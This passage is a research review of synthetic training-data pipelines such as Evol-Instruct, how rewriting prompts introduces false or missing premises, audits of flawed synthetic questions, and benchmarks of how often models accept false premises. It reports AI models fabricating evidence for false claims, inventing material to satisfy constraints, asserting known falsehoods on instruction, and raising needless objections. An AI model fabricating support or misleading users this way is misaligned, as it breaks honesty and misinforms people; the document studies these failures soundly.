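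Auto Evol-Instruct uses a similar test to choose its rewriting procedure. A model proposes several revised versions of the procedure, five by default, and the program tries each on 50 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures. A reply counts as a failure if it includes a phrase like "please provide", or starts with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, because such replies usually mean that the prompt lacks something. In one example, the seed prompt is to classify a dog, a cat and an ant. The rewritten prompt requires seven categories but leaves out the animals, and the teacher replies that it has nothing to classify.

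It is reasonable to count that prompt as a failure, because it is missing a premise. But a rewriting procedure can avoid such replies either by producing complete prompts or by producing incomplete ones for which the teacher guesses the missing part, and the test gives both the same score. A prompt with a false premise also gets a perfect score if the teacher accepts the premise. The model that revises the procedure helps counteract this by checking the rewrites for contradictions, but its review of the restaurant problem suggests that it misses some of them.

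Other people have removed objections from finished datasets. In May 2023, *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, by the programmer Willison, compared the 70,000 published Evol-Instruct pairs with a version from which someone had deleted "alignment / moralizing". The aim was to train a model without built-in values so that others could add their own. The stripped version lacked 15,026 pairs (21% of the total). Willison found that the script deleted every reply containing any of a list of strings, including "I'm sorry,", "respectful" and "morally". This filter is harsher than the original one because it removes replies that begin "I'm sorry, but" regardless of length.

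Willison soon found deletions that looked accidental. One prompt asked for the most frequent digit in a text but did not include the text, and the deleted reply had apologised and asked for it. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 15,026 replies were useful objections like this. Many were presumably refusals of harmful requests, and words like "respectful" would also match ordinary advice.

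The deleted reply in this example contains "sorry" and is only 33 words long, so Evol-Instruct's own filter should have removed it before publication. The pair may have been one of the seeds, to which the filter may not have applied, or the filter may have missed it. Either way, the published data contained more short objections than the paper's description suggests.

### What pipelines of 2025 and 2026 kept and changed

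The basic recipe is still in use. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing* to build Infinity Instruct Subject, a dataset of about 1.5 million prompts. They kept the requests for deeper, more specific, more varied and more reasoning-heavy prompts, and added a check in which a large model judges each rewrite's quality and its similarity to the seed. The similarity check could catch a rewrite that changes the subject, but probably not one that adds a single false clause.

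Two of their other changes could increase the risk. They chose seeds partly because the subject was rare in existing data or because a base model predicted the text badly. A rewriting model is presumably more likely to make factual errors on such subjects. They also expanded each accepted prompt into a conversation of up to four rounds. If the first answer accepts a false premise, later rounds can build on it as if it were true.

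In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) reused the earlier wording, asking GPT-4o for maths problems that were "a bit harder" but still reasonable, with 10 to 20 extra words and one to three extra operations. GPT-4o also wrote the answers. They changed how the seed problems were chosen. Before each round, the student model attempts the available problems, and the pipeline selects those whose answers the student is least certain of. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes this as a broader shift from pipelines that generate and filter a whole dataset before training to ones that respond to the learner's weaknesses. In *ANDES* (2026), an AI agent requests data for one ability at a time and uses a report on the results to adjust its next request.

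Seed quality matters more when a pipeline chooses seeds by difficulty. Kessler and colleagues found that seeds that were hard for the student led to new problems that were also hard for it. A problem may be hard because it requires careful reasoning or because its conditions make no sense, and you can't tell which from the student's uncertainty alone. If flawed seeds make the student uncertain, the pipeline will select them more often and may pass their flaws on to the new problems.

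Other pipelines reduce the need for a model to invent facts. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from web pages instead of seed prompts. A model reads a page and writes a request from a user who might have reason to ask about it. The page supplies real information, but it may be wrong or the model may misread it. A second step scores each request on seven criteria and discards those with fewer than three points. Technical accuracy is one of the criteria, but a request can fail it and still get three points from the others. The researchers describe no separate check of premises in their dataset of a million prompts.

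For research questions, the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter approach. Its pipeline collects facts through web search and links them in a network, takes tables from real websites, and builds questions from both with a formal method that lets a program check the answers. A false premise could still enter through a mistake on a website, but the question writer has less freedom to make one up. Kessler and colleagues got a similar guarantee for a game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They started from a solved example, such as 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, and replaced two of its numbers with unknowns, so every new problem had at least one solution.

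Programming tasks allow the tightest limits on what a rewrite may add. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) allows each rewrite to introduce at most one new constraint, which must concern the structure of the code so that a program can check it without running the code. Any solution to the new task must also solve the old one. These rules leave almost no room for a rewrite to add a claim about the world, but they would be hard to apply to factual questions.

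*MCP-Flow* (2025) uses a pipeline to generate requests that train models to use software tools. If a request lacks a value that a tool needs, the pipeline generates a valid one and rewrites the request to include it. For example, it might add a city to a request for a weather forecast. This is mostly harmless, because users are the authority on which city they mean. But a student model trained only on completed requests would get no practice in asking for missing premises, and some developers worry about this lack of objections.

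Some newer filters check whether the reply did what the prompt demanded. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline that discards both prompt and reply if the reply misses a constraint. If a prompt asks for three studies in which antibiotics cured flu, such a filter would discard a reply that says there are none but pass one that invents three. Among the pairs that passed, the paper reports some replies with material "made up simply to satisfy the constraints" and some prompts with constraints that contradicted each other. A filter for compliance may do more damage than the old rule about "sorry" because it can remove a correction of any length and in any tone.

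Some newer pipelines train the rewriting model itself. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, reward it for writing instructions that the student, which they call the Follower, fails to carry out. They acknowledge that instructions may become "conflicting or invalid" as they grow more complex, so a filter gives such instructions no reward. For an instruction that passes, the reward is

R = 1 − A

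where A is the share of its constraints that the Follower's reply satisfies. The method works well by its own measure. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 73.9 to 78.6, compared with 75.9 when the instructions did not get harder.

The filter is the weak point because it is a copy of the Follower and so probably misses the same errors. Suppose an instruction has K constraints, two of which contradict each other, and the filter lets it through. No reply can satisfy both, so A is at most (K − 1)/K and the reward is at least 1/K if the scoring is accurate. With four constraints, the rewriting model's reward is at least 0.25 however good the Follower becomes. The reward for ordinary difficult instructions falls as the Follower improves, so the relative advantage of undetected contradictions grows.

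False factual premises have a different effect under the same rule. If an instruction asks for three sentences on why the queen forages less in late summer, a Follower that accepts the false premise can still satisfy every constraint. The rewriting model then gets no reward, so its training doesn't encourage it to add premises that the Follower readily accepts. But when it is the Follower's turn to train, it gets the full reward for that answer.

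The judge in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) has stricter instructions. It must check whether each synthetic example is valid and serves the purpose the pipeline generated it for. It may not repair the example, give credit for a plausible but wrong answer, or infer "unstated facts". The last rule roughly forbids accommodation and should help most with missing premises. To reject the question about the queen bee, the judge would still need to have learned which bees collect nectar or look it up, which its instructions allow it to do with tools.

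## How many synthetic prompts are flawed?

Published estimates range from less than 1% to nearly half, partly because researchers have counted different things. A question is flawed if it has no right answer, for example because its conditions contradict each other. A good question can also be paired with a wrong answer. Only flawed questions are evidence that rewriting adds false premises, but some audits count both faults together. None of the audits below checks whether the factual presuppositions of complicated prompts are true.

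### Maths problems

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*RV-Syn*, 2025) drew 1,000 problem-solution pairs from each of six training sets. They had GPT-4o label each pair as correct, a problem error (the problem contradicts itself or has no solution) or a solution error (the problem is sound but the solution is wrong).

| Training set | Source of the problems | Flawed questions | Flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
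| Numina-Math | People and models | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Mammoth2 | Web pages | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| RV-Syn | A model, working from a program that computes the answer | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| MathScale | A model, working from topics and concepts | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Jiuzhang3.0 | A model, working from maths texts | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| ScaleQuest | A model trained to write problems | 5.6% | 8.0% |

Flawed solutions outnumber flawed questions in every set. The two sets with the most human-written material have few flawed questions, but so does RV-Syn, and the gap between 0.6% and 0.9% is only three problems in a thousand. Numina-Math is also partly synthetic, so it isn't a purely human-written baseline. More importantly, none of the six sets comes mainly from a pipeline that makes existing prompts harder. Wang and colleagues discuss WizardMath, which does this by applying Evol-Instruct to maths, but they left it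 out of this audit.

GPT-4o may also have missed many flaws. Wang and colleagues tested it on another model's solutions to benchmark problems, where its verdicts matched the known answers about 94% of the time. They did not test it on flawed questions. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) gave it 4,000 questions, half of them flawed, and it classified about 72% correctly. Its scores imply that it accepted roughly two in five of the flawed questions and rejected 11% to 16% of the sound ones. In the RV-Syn audit it rejected less than 6% of each set, so it seems to have been more lenient there, perhaps because it saw a solution next to each question. The rates in the table are therefore probably too low.

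A much higher figure comes from part of the Numina-Math collection. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to check solutions to competition problems. They ran this checker eight times on each of 8,192 problem-solution pairs, sampled from 62,108 that a model had derived from American maths contest problems. It marked nearly half of the pairs as wrong with high confidence. Shi and Jin examined ten of the pairs that failed all eight checks and agreed with the checker on every one. That sample is small, and a checker that was right only four times in five would still get all ten right about once in nine tries.

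These pairs make up only about 7% of the 860,000 in the collection, so the two audits can both be right. Shi and Jin's checker did not separate flawed questions from wrong solutions, so the share of flawed questions could be anything up to half.

One of their examples has both faults. A rabbit starts at (2, 3) on a board that runs from (0, 0) to (6, 5) and makes random one-unit jumps until it reaches an edge. The task is to choose, from five options, the probability that it ends on the top or bottom edge. The true probability, 4/7, is not among them. The teacher's solution uses a wrong value halfway through and arrives at 17/24, option C, thereby accepting the false premise that one of the options is right.

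According to Shi and Jin, the makers of the collection found that training on this part slightly lowered performance. They planned to remove all their synthetic data until they could reliably generate good problems.

### What kinds of flaw?

In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026) audited questions without their solutions. They had five models of different sizes write 10,000 new questions based on problems from the same collection. Based on preliminary experiments, they report that fewer than 30% of these were flawed. To save experts' time, they had one of the five models, Qwen2.5-72B, pick about 4,000 questions, aiming for three flawed ones to every sound one. At least two mathematics experts then checked each question. The final set, ValiMath, has 2,147 questions, of which 848 (39%) are flawed. This isn't a natural rate, because the researchers deliberately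 looked for flawed questions.

The experts' labels are more useful for showing what goes wrong:

| Flaw | Questions | Share of the flawed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions contradict each other | 300 | 35% |
| One condition is impossible by itself, such as a negative area | 171 | 20% |
| The text includes stray instructions or gives away the answer | 143 | 17% |
| Language or formatting errors | 119 | 14% |
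| A necessary condition is missing | 115 | 14% |

Contradictory and impossible conditions, the flaws most like false premises, are together about four times as common as missing conditions. The true difference may be smaller, because experts recorded only the first check that a question failed, and the check for missing conditions came last. Still, an experiment on missing conditions alone would cover only a small part of the flaws in maths problems written by models.

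Shen and colleagues also built an automatic filter, MathQ-Verify, in which a model performs the same checks in order. When they kept only the ValiMath questions that five different models all passed, 714 remained, and 54 of these (7.6%) were still flawed. This filtering also discarded about half of the sound questions. A developer could accept that loss, since synthetic questions are easy to generate, but the remaining flaws would be the ones that are hardest for models to detect. If the teacher is a similar model, it will probably miss many of them too.

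*MathDebugger* sorts flawed questions into four types: unclear wording, missing conditions, contradictions and "unrealistic" problems. The last type includes problems whose answer is a fractional number of people, and settings that violate common sense or laws of nature. It comes closest to a false factual premise, because a solver needs outside knowledge to recognise it. But Liang and colleagues prompted models to produce flawed questions and then balanced the set at 500 of each type, so their numbers don't show how often such problems arise by accident.

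Their work does show how difficult the judgement is. Trained annotators agreed less about contradictions in competition-style problems than about any other type of flaw. In one such problem, the other conditions fix an angle exactly, but the text adds that the angle is either 30° or 45°. OpenAI's o1 treated the extra clause as a plausible alternative and declared the question sound. The maths-specialised version of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model detected flaws less accurately than the general version, on both the simple and the harder questions.

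### Harder problems are more often invalid

Complication pipelines are meant to make prompts harder, so it matters whether harder prompts are more often flawed. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a model write variations on 7,500 competition problems, each with an intended answer. They measured difficulty by how often a smaller student model solved each new problem in 16 attempts. They called a problem valid if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, independently reached the intended answer. Problems that the student solved less often were also less likely to be valid.

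This measure also combines two faults, because the answers can differ when the question makes no sense or when a sensible question has a wrong intended solution. Gemini presumably makes more mistakes on harder problems, which would exaggerate the trend.

Invalid problems can also produce more invalid problems. One version of SPARQ reused its hardest solvable problems as seeds and tried to cover a wide range of skills. The student trained on its output scored 44% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 47% for a student whose training problems all came directly from the original seeds. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that the first version kept selecting problems that were hard because they were illogical, then rewrote them into more illogical problems. Questions also become less valid over time in R-Zero, a system in which one model writes increasingly difficult questions for another.

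Synthetic problems can be hard without often being flawed. For RV-Syn, Wang and colleagues had a model write a program that computes an answer, ran the program, and then had a model turn it into a word problem. They discarded the 16% of programs that failed to run, then dropped 37% of the remaining problems because no written solution reached the program's answer. The problems left were the hardest of the seven sets they compared. A maths model solved 56% of them, against 76% for ScaleQuest, yet GPT-4o marked fewer than 1% as flawed. The method works because the program computes the answer before the question is written, whereas Evol-Instruct writes the question first. It wouldn't work for many factual questions, because no program could supply the answer.

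In SPARQ, invalid problems did no visible harm in training. With about 33,000 training examples, a student model trained mostly on hard problems scored over 2.5 percentage points higher on MATH than one trained mostly on easy problems, even though more of the hard problems were probably invalid. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can tolerate a lot of faulty data.

### What a benchmark of sound questions can't detect

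That conclusion applies to solving problems, and it leaves open whether the student became more willing to accept false premises. Suppose that a share q of the questions in a test are flawed. Let a be the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and c the share of flawed questions to which it gives a corrective reply. Its score is then

(1 − q)a + qc

Havrilla and colleagues tested their student models on MATH and on AIME, an American maths contest. The questions in both are meant to be sound, so the scores depend almost entirely on how well a student solves sound questions, not on how often it corrects flawed ones. For example, two hypothetical students that each solve 47% of sound questions would both score 47% on a sound benchmark, even if one corrected 80% of flawed questions and the other 5%. If a fifth of the questions were flawed and corrections counted as right answers,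 they would score 53.6% and 38.6%.

Such a benchmark even gives developers a slight incentive to train models that object less, because a model can lose points for objecting to a sound question but can't gain any for objecting to a flawed one. A developer who chooses between training sets by benchmark score will therefore not notice if one of them teaches models to accept any premise.

SPARQ's method of selecting training replies may have taught the student model to overlook contradictions. The pipeline kept a student's solution only if it reached the intended answer. If a problem's conditions contradicted each other, the pipeline would have dropped any reply that pointed this out, and only replies that worked around the contradiction could enter the training data. The student's MATH score rose from 38% to 47%, but nobody measured whether it also learned to overlook contradictions.

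### Instructions about things that aren't there

Open-ended prompts are harder to audit because they often have no single right answer. *Self-Instruct* (2022) reports an early attempt. It introduced the method behind Alpaca, whose prompts Xu and colleagues used as seeds for Evol-Instruct. GPT-3 wrote 52,445 instructions, some with accompanying material such as a text to summarise, and one of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 200. In that sample, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% had suitable accompanying material, and 58% had an acceptable answer. Only 54% passed on all three counts.

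None of the three criteria covers false premises. A request to explain why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon could easily pass as a valid task. Alpaca's data came from a newer model than GPT-3 and a revised prompt, so its rates may differ.

Volunteers who cleaned up Alpaca found many instructions that referred to missing material. The *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* gives several examples. One instruction asks for a summary of "the given article" but provides only a link to the BBC's website. The model could not open links, yet it produced a confident paragraph about protests in Belarus. Another instruction asks the model to classify a shape and includes a note that a picture is attached. There was no picture, but the model answered "Triangle". A third asks for a larger font, and the reply states that the font size "has been increased to 12 points".

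These prompts have missing premises because they lack something the model needs. They also have a false premise, since "the given article" presupposes that the model has received an article, and each answer accepts it. The Alpaca examples are therefore the clearest evidence so far that a published training set can contain prompts with faulty premises paired with answers that accept them. The volunteers did not count how many such examples the set contained.

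In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) compared 300 Alpaca items that do not appear in the cleaned version with similar items from that version, without showing annotators which was which. Three of the researchers agreed on 146 clear errors. Of these, 77 were noise such as stray placeholder text, 29 involved something a text-only model can't handle, such as an image or a web page, and 13 lacked necessary information. The rest were wrong or unsuitable answers. The 42 errors involving unusable inputs or missing information, 29% of the total, were prompts that the model could not properly carry out as given. The researchers argue that a model should ask for missing information instead of inventing it.

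The sample consisted of items that the volunteers had removed or changed, so it doesn't show how common such errors were in Alpaca as a whole. The researchers also had no category for questions with false premises, since their category for factual errors covers only answers.

All of these flaws were in the prompts before anyone complicated them. If Evol-Instruct rewrites the request about the BBC article to ask for a comparison with two other reports, the new prompt still presupposes an article that isn't there.

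### Prompts that people write

Questions written by people can contain false premises too. About a quarter of the Reddit questions in CREPE contain a false presupposition, so a pipeline that had false premises in 5% of its prompts would have a lower rate. But people often go to Reddit because something has confused them, and prompts they write specifically for training may well be sounder. Still, a developer who replaces synthetic prompts with real users' questions may end up with more false premises.

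An audit of rewriting should compare each complicated prompt with its own seed, because totals can hide part of the effect. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 seeds, 50 contain a false premise. Rewriting removes it from 10 of them and adds one to 40 seeds that were sound. The share of flawed prompts rises from 5% to 8%, but an auditor who compared only the totals would see 30 more flawed prompts and miss that rewriting had created 40.

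Complicating prompts could also do harm without raising the share that are flawed, if it makes teacher models less likely to correct false premises. In the short question "Why do goldfish forget everything within seconds?", the premise is easy to see and a good teacher will probably correct it. If the same premise appears in the middle of a long request for a lesson plan with a quiz, a budget and a table of equipment, the teacher may deal with everything else and repeat the myth in passing. To test this, researchers would have to give the same teacher the same false premises in both short and complicated prompts and count the corrections.

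## How is acceptance of false premises measured, and how do current models do?

The harm a prompt with a false premise can do depends on how often the teacher model corrects the premise. Since about 2022, researchers have measured how often models do this, mostly by asking them questions with false premises and counting the replies that correct them. Scores on one recent test range from 2% to 91%, and tests differ in what they count as a correction.

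### Real questions and written ones

Yu and colleagues took CREPE's questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, because they expected invented mistakes to differ from real ones. To avoid fact-checking 8,400 questions from scratch, they relied on each question's most upvoted comment. Two annotators judged whether that comment exposed a false presupposition in the question, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators found false presuppositions in about a quarter of the questions, but that share depends on the definition. Another team that used the same forum found 10%, because it left out premises that the comment only partly rejected.

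In a sample of 50, the most common mistake was a false main claim, as in "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", when power plants don't store current. Another 22% involved a false connection between facts. For example, one person asked why today's high technology can't reproduce Roman concrete, and the top comment explained that the obstacle was a lost recipe, not a lack of technology. Few of the mistakes were simple factual slips. About a third of the corrections contained no signal word such as "not" or "actually", so a program that searched replies for such words would miss them.

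People may ask chatbots different questions than they ask on Reddit. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 real users' chatbot questions from WildChat and found that about 13 had false presuppositions. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 21%.

Two tests from 2023 followed CREPE. (QA)² uses questions that people typed into a search engine, and FalseQA contains questions with false premises and questions with true ones, for both training and testing. Later tests are harder. Cancer-Myth, from 2025, has 585 questions about cancer that a model wrote and experts checked. One might ask how to tell the family that nothing more can be done, even though the cancer described is treatable. No model tested corrected more than 43% of the false premises. MultiHoax, also from 2025, requires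 a model to combine several facts to detect the false premise. PCBench plants errors in the premises of reasoning problems, and most of the models tested relied heavily on being explicitly told to look for errors.

### The same claim, pressed harder

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how firmly the user takes a claim for granted. They collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Most came from a game that rewards players for writing misleading claims based on Wikipedia. They turned each claim into five prompts, as the invented examples below show.

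| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0. Neutral | Do antibiotics cure flu? |
| 1. Mild | I've heard that antibiotics cure flu. Is that right? |
| 2. Unequivocal | Which studies show how well antibiotics cure flu? |
| 3. Writing request | Write an article about how antibiotics cure flu. |
| 4. Writing demand | Write a report proving that antibiotics cure flu, and cite medical authorities. |

A judge model then labelled each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. On 397 replies that people had also labelled, the judge's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.93. A reply counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one, or stayed neutral on a claim that was partly true. The researchers tested each model with and without *reasoning*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. These are the shares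 of accurate replies, averaged over the five levels, for models available in December 2025:

| Model | False claims, without → with reasoning | True claims | Mixed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% → 58% | 64% → 75% | 26% → 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% → 67% | 77% → 70% | 7% → 9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% → 66% | 80% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
| GPT-5 Mini (minimal → medium) | 63% → 68% | 74% → 74% | 22% → 18% |
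| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 70% → 83% | 19% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 74% | 87% → 86% | 4% → 4% |

Even with reasoning, the models left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged. These averages include the neutral questions, which presuppose nothing and which the models handled better. At level 4, the models left 37% to 70% unchallenged.

Missing knowledge can't fully explain the decline, because the claim stays the same while the wording changes. A model that answers "no" to the neutral question about flu and then writes the article evidently has the relevant fact. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the models supported false claims, along with the reasoning before each reply. In 57% of cases the reasoning contained some doubt. In 43% the model left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it made up evidence, almost always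 in response to a writing request or demand.

The two highest levels can be read another way, though, because a model may treat a request for an article supporting a claim as a persuasive writing exercise. Level 2 is closer to the question about the queen bee.

The last column is relevant to contestable premises because it shows how often each model stayed neutral on mixed claims. No model did so on more than about a quarter of them, and reasoning sharply reduced the share for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models took sides more often when they reasoned, which improved their results on plainly true or false claims but worsened them on mixed ones.

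### Nonsense in technical language

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, uses questions whose premises make no sense. Its second version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written in real terminology. One technique is to invent a plausible-sounding framework, and another is to apply a real mechanism to something it can't affect. Such questions are harder to recognize as nonsense than obviously absurd ones.

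Three judge models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, describes results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Its page gives no date, but the newest OpenAI model on it is GPT-5.4. A selection:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (several agents) | 67% |
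| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

On 7 May 2026, Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to the project page, *BullshitBench v2*. The model pushed back clearly on 34 questions, pushed back partly on 39, and accepted the false premise in 27.

Model size doesn't explain the differences. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion, yet Qwen pushed back six times as often. Google's score fell from one version of Gemini to the next. Arena concludes that developers can train this behaviour. That seems right, although the comparison can't be used to identify which part of the training was responsible.

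Reasoning often lowered scores here, whereas it raised them in the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a blog critique of the method, offers a partial explanation. Among 25 pairs of settings for the same model, more reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made little difference in 6. Outside the Claude family, reasoning tended to make replies longer. The judges must consider whether the answer outweighs the pushback, so a longer answer can obscure an objection that the model did make. But the correlation between added length and change in score was only about −0.38, so length explains at most part of the drop.

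Orbis also searched the 3,242 replies that the judges marked as acceptance and found that 194 (6%) explicitly recognised a problem with the premise, using phrases such as "not a real concept". In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and used it to build a scoring system for board resolutions. All three judges gave the caveat no credit. Their scoring seems harsh as a measure of what the model noticed, but reasonable as a measure of what the user receives, as Orbis concedes. Measuring what the user receives is also more useful for evaluating a teacher model, because training a student model on this reply would reinforce adding a short caveat and then accepting the premise.

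### System cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model and its test results, already had a section on false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores are not comparable with those in earlier cards.

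Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has no section on false premises, but it contains two related results. Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow an instruction to assert something it knows to be false, when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. On factual questions answered from memory, it abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Neither result measures how it responds to a false premise, but together they are a reason not to assume that it would score above 80%.

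### Why one error rate is not enough

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so the benchmark can't detect over-correction. Measuring over-correction requires questions with true premises and a second error rate. Let H (hits) be the share of false premises that a model corrects, and F (false alarms) the share of true premises that it wrongly "corrects".

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two. Suppose that each premise makes a stronger or weaker impression of falsehood on the model, which we can write as a number x. For true premises x varies around 0, and for false ones around some higher value d. In both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model objects whenever x is above a threshold k. Let z(P) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share P of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.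 Then

z(F) = −k and z(H) = d − k

Subtracting the first from the second gives d, the *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

This measures how well the model distinguishes false premises from true ones. The *bias* is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold, k − d/2, which works out as

bias = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A positive bias means that the model is reluctant to object, and a negative one that it objects readily.

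Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model corrects 60% of false premises before some training and 40% afterwards. What has changed depends on the false alarms:

| | H | F | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After, if false alarms fall too | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| After, if false alarms stay the same | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

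If false alarms fall to 4%, the model still distinguishes true premises from false ones about as well as before, but it objects less. This is the pattern a learned habit of going along with premises should produce, and an instruction or some corrective examples might undo it. If false alarms stay at 10%, the model has become worse at recognising false premises, and encouraging it to object would also produce more needless objections. A test with only false premises can't distinguish the two cases, because the score drops from 60% to 40% in both.

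Wang and colleagues measured both how often models accept false premises and how often they wrongly reject true ones. They tested a range of methods for catching false premises on four sets of questions, using Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models. In almost every setting, methods that did better on false premises did worse on true ones. Simply asking the question gave the best results on true premises but rarely led the model to correct a false one. Asking the model to identify any false premise first led to more corrections but worse results on true premises.

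They traced the trouble to fact-checking. In one experiment they gave models the presuppositions as separate statements and had them judge each one true or false. Half of the statements came from questions in which a program had swapped names to make a fact false. Their counts imply the following values:

| Model and evidence | False statements rejected (H) | True statements rejected (F) | Sensitivity | Bias |
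|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, no evidence | 98% | 91% | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, four passages | 95% | 57% | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no evidence | 92% | 26% | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages and reasoning | 96% | 47% | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 94% | 24% | 2.2 | −0.4 |

Gemma without evidence ranks first on false statements alone but last by sensitivity, because it rejected nearly everything. The bias is negative in every row, so models that seldom object when answering a question object too readily when asked to check a statement. How often a model objects therefore depends heavily on the task, so a single score can't describe it.

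How much each error matters also depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues graded replies from 1 to 5 and weighted the average grades by the share they had found in WildChat:

expected score = 0.13 × (grade on false premises) + 0.87 × (grade on true premises)

By this measure, simply asking the question was the best method. A method that raised the grade on false premises by one point would still do worse overall if it lowered the other grade by more than about 0.15.

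For example, given 1,000 questions, 130 of them with false premises, the invented model above would correct 78 false premises and raise 87 needless objections before training. After training, with the higher threshold, it would correct 52 and raise 35. Its total errors fall from 139 to 113, although it accepts 26 more false premises. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is, which the formula leaves out. A needless objection usually wastes a little time, whereas accepting a false premise could lead someone to take antibiotics for flu, which may do harm. People who ask about medicine may also hold false beliefs more often than the average user, as Wang and colleagues point out.

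### Other ways to misread a score

Asking a model about a fact directly can show whether it accepted a premise out of ignorance, but the test must include true statements as well as false ones. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the false presuppositions from Cancer-Myth as plain statements, without any evidence, it rejected 93% of them. It also rejected 67% of the true presuppositions, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 1.0, which means that much of its apparent knowledge was a tendency to answer "false".

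Whether a reply passes also depends on the judge's instructions. One example is the reply to the bee question that discusses only *workers* and never mentions the queen. A judge prompt in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) would probably pass it, because the prompt accepts an implicit challenge or an appropriate reframing of the question. BullshitBench requires clear pushback and would give the reply partial credit at best. The judge used by Sathyanathan and colleagues would probably label it neutral, which counts as a failure on a false claim.

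Judge models also make mistakes. If a judge model has a fact wrong, such as whether queens forage, it can't recognise a correction as right. *Authority Bias in Language Models* reduces this risk by giving the judge the false presupposition and the correct information along with the reply. Even then, judges may apply the same scale differently. Orbis found that the three judges in BullshitBench gave differing grades to 30% of replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the middle grade about 5% of the time, against roughly 20% for the other two. GPT-5.2 rated OpenAI's models about a quarter of a point higher than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 2. A gap of a few points between two models on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

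Finally, a model's reply depends on its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. If these require the model to choose one of four options or reply with only a name, it cannot point out a false premise without disobeying them. Such a test measures how well the model follows instructions as much as how well it recognises false premises. Adding a warning about false premises to the prompt can raise both the score and the number of false alarms. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and two tests are comparable only if their prompts are similar.

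### These models as teachers

Teacher models usually answer synthetic prompts one at a time, without being told to check the premises. Wang and colleagues tested similar plain questioning and found that models rarely corrected false premises. Given that result and the 26% to 42% of false claims that went unchallenged in late 2025, many teachers probably accept a substantial share of the false premises they receive, though filters still determine which replies stay in the training data.

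Complicating a prompt may make models less likely to challenge its false premises. A rewrite often turns a short question into a request for a report, a plan or a list of evidence. That moves it from something like level 0 or 2 towards level 3, where models challenged fewer claims. The comparison is imperfect, because a prompt can be long and demanding without asking the model to support its false part. None of these tests used prompts from a complication pipeline, so the size of the effect is unknown.

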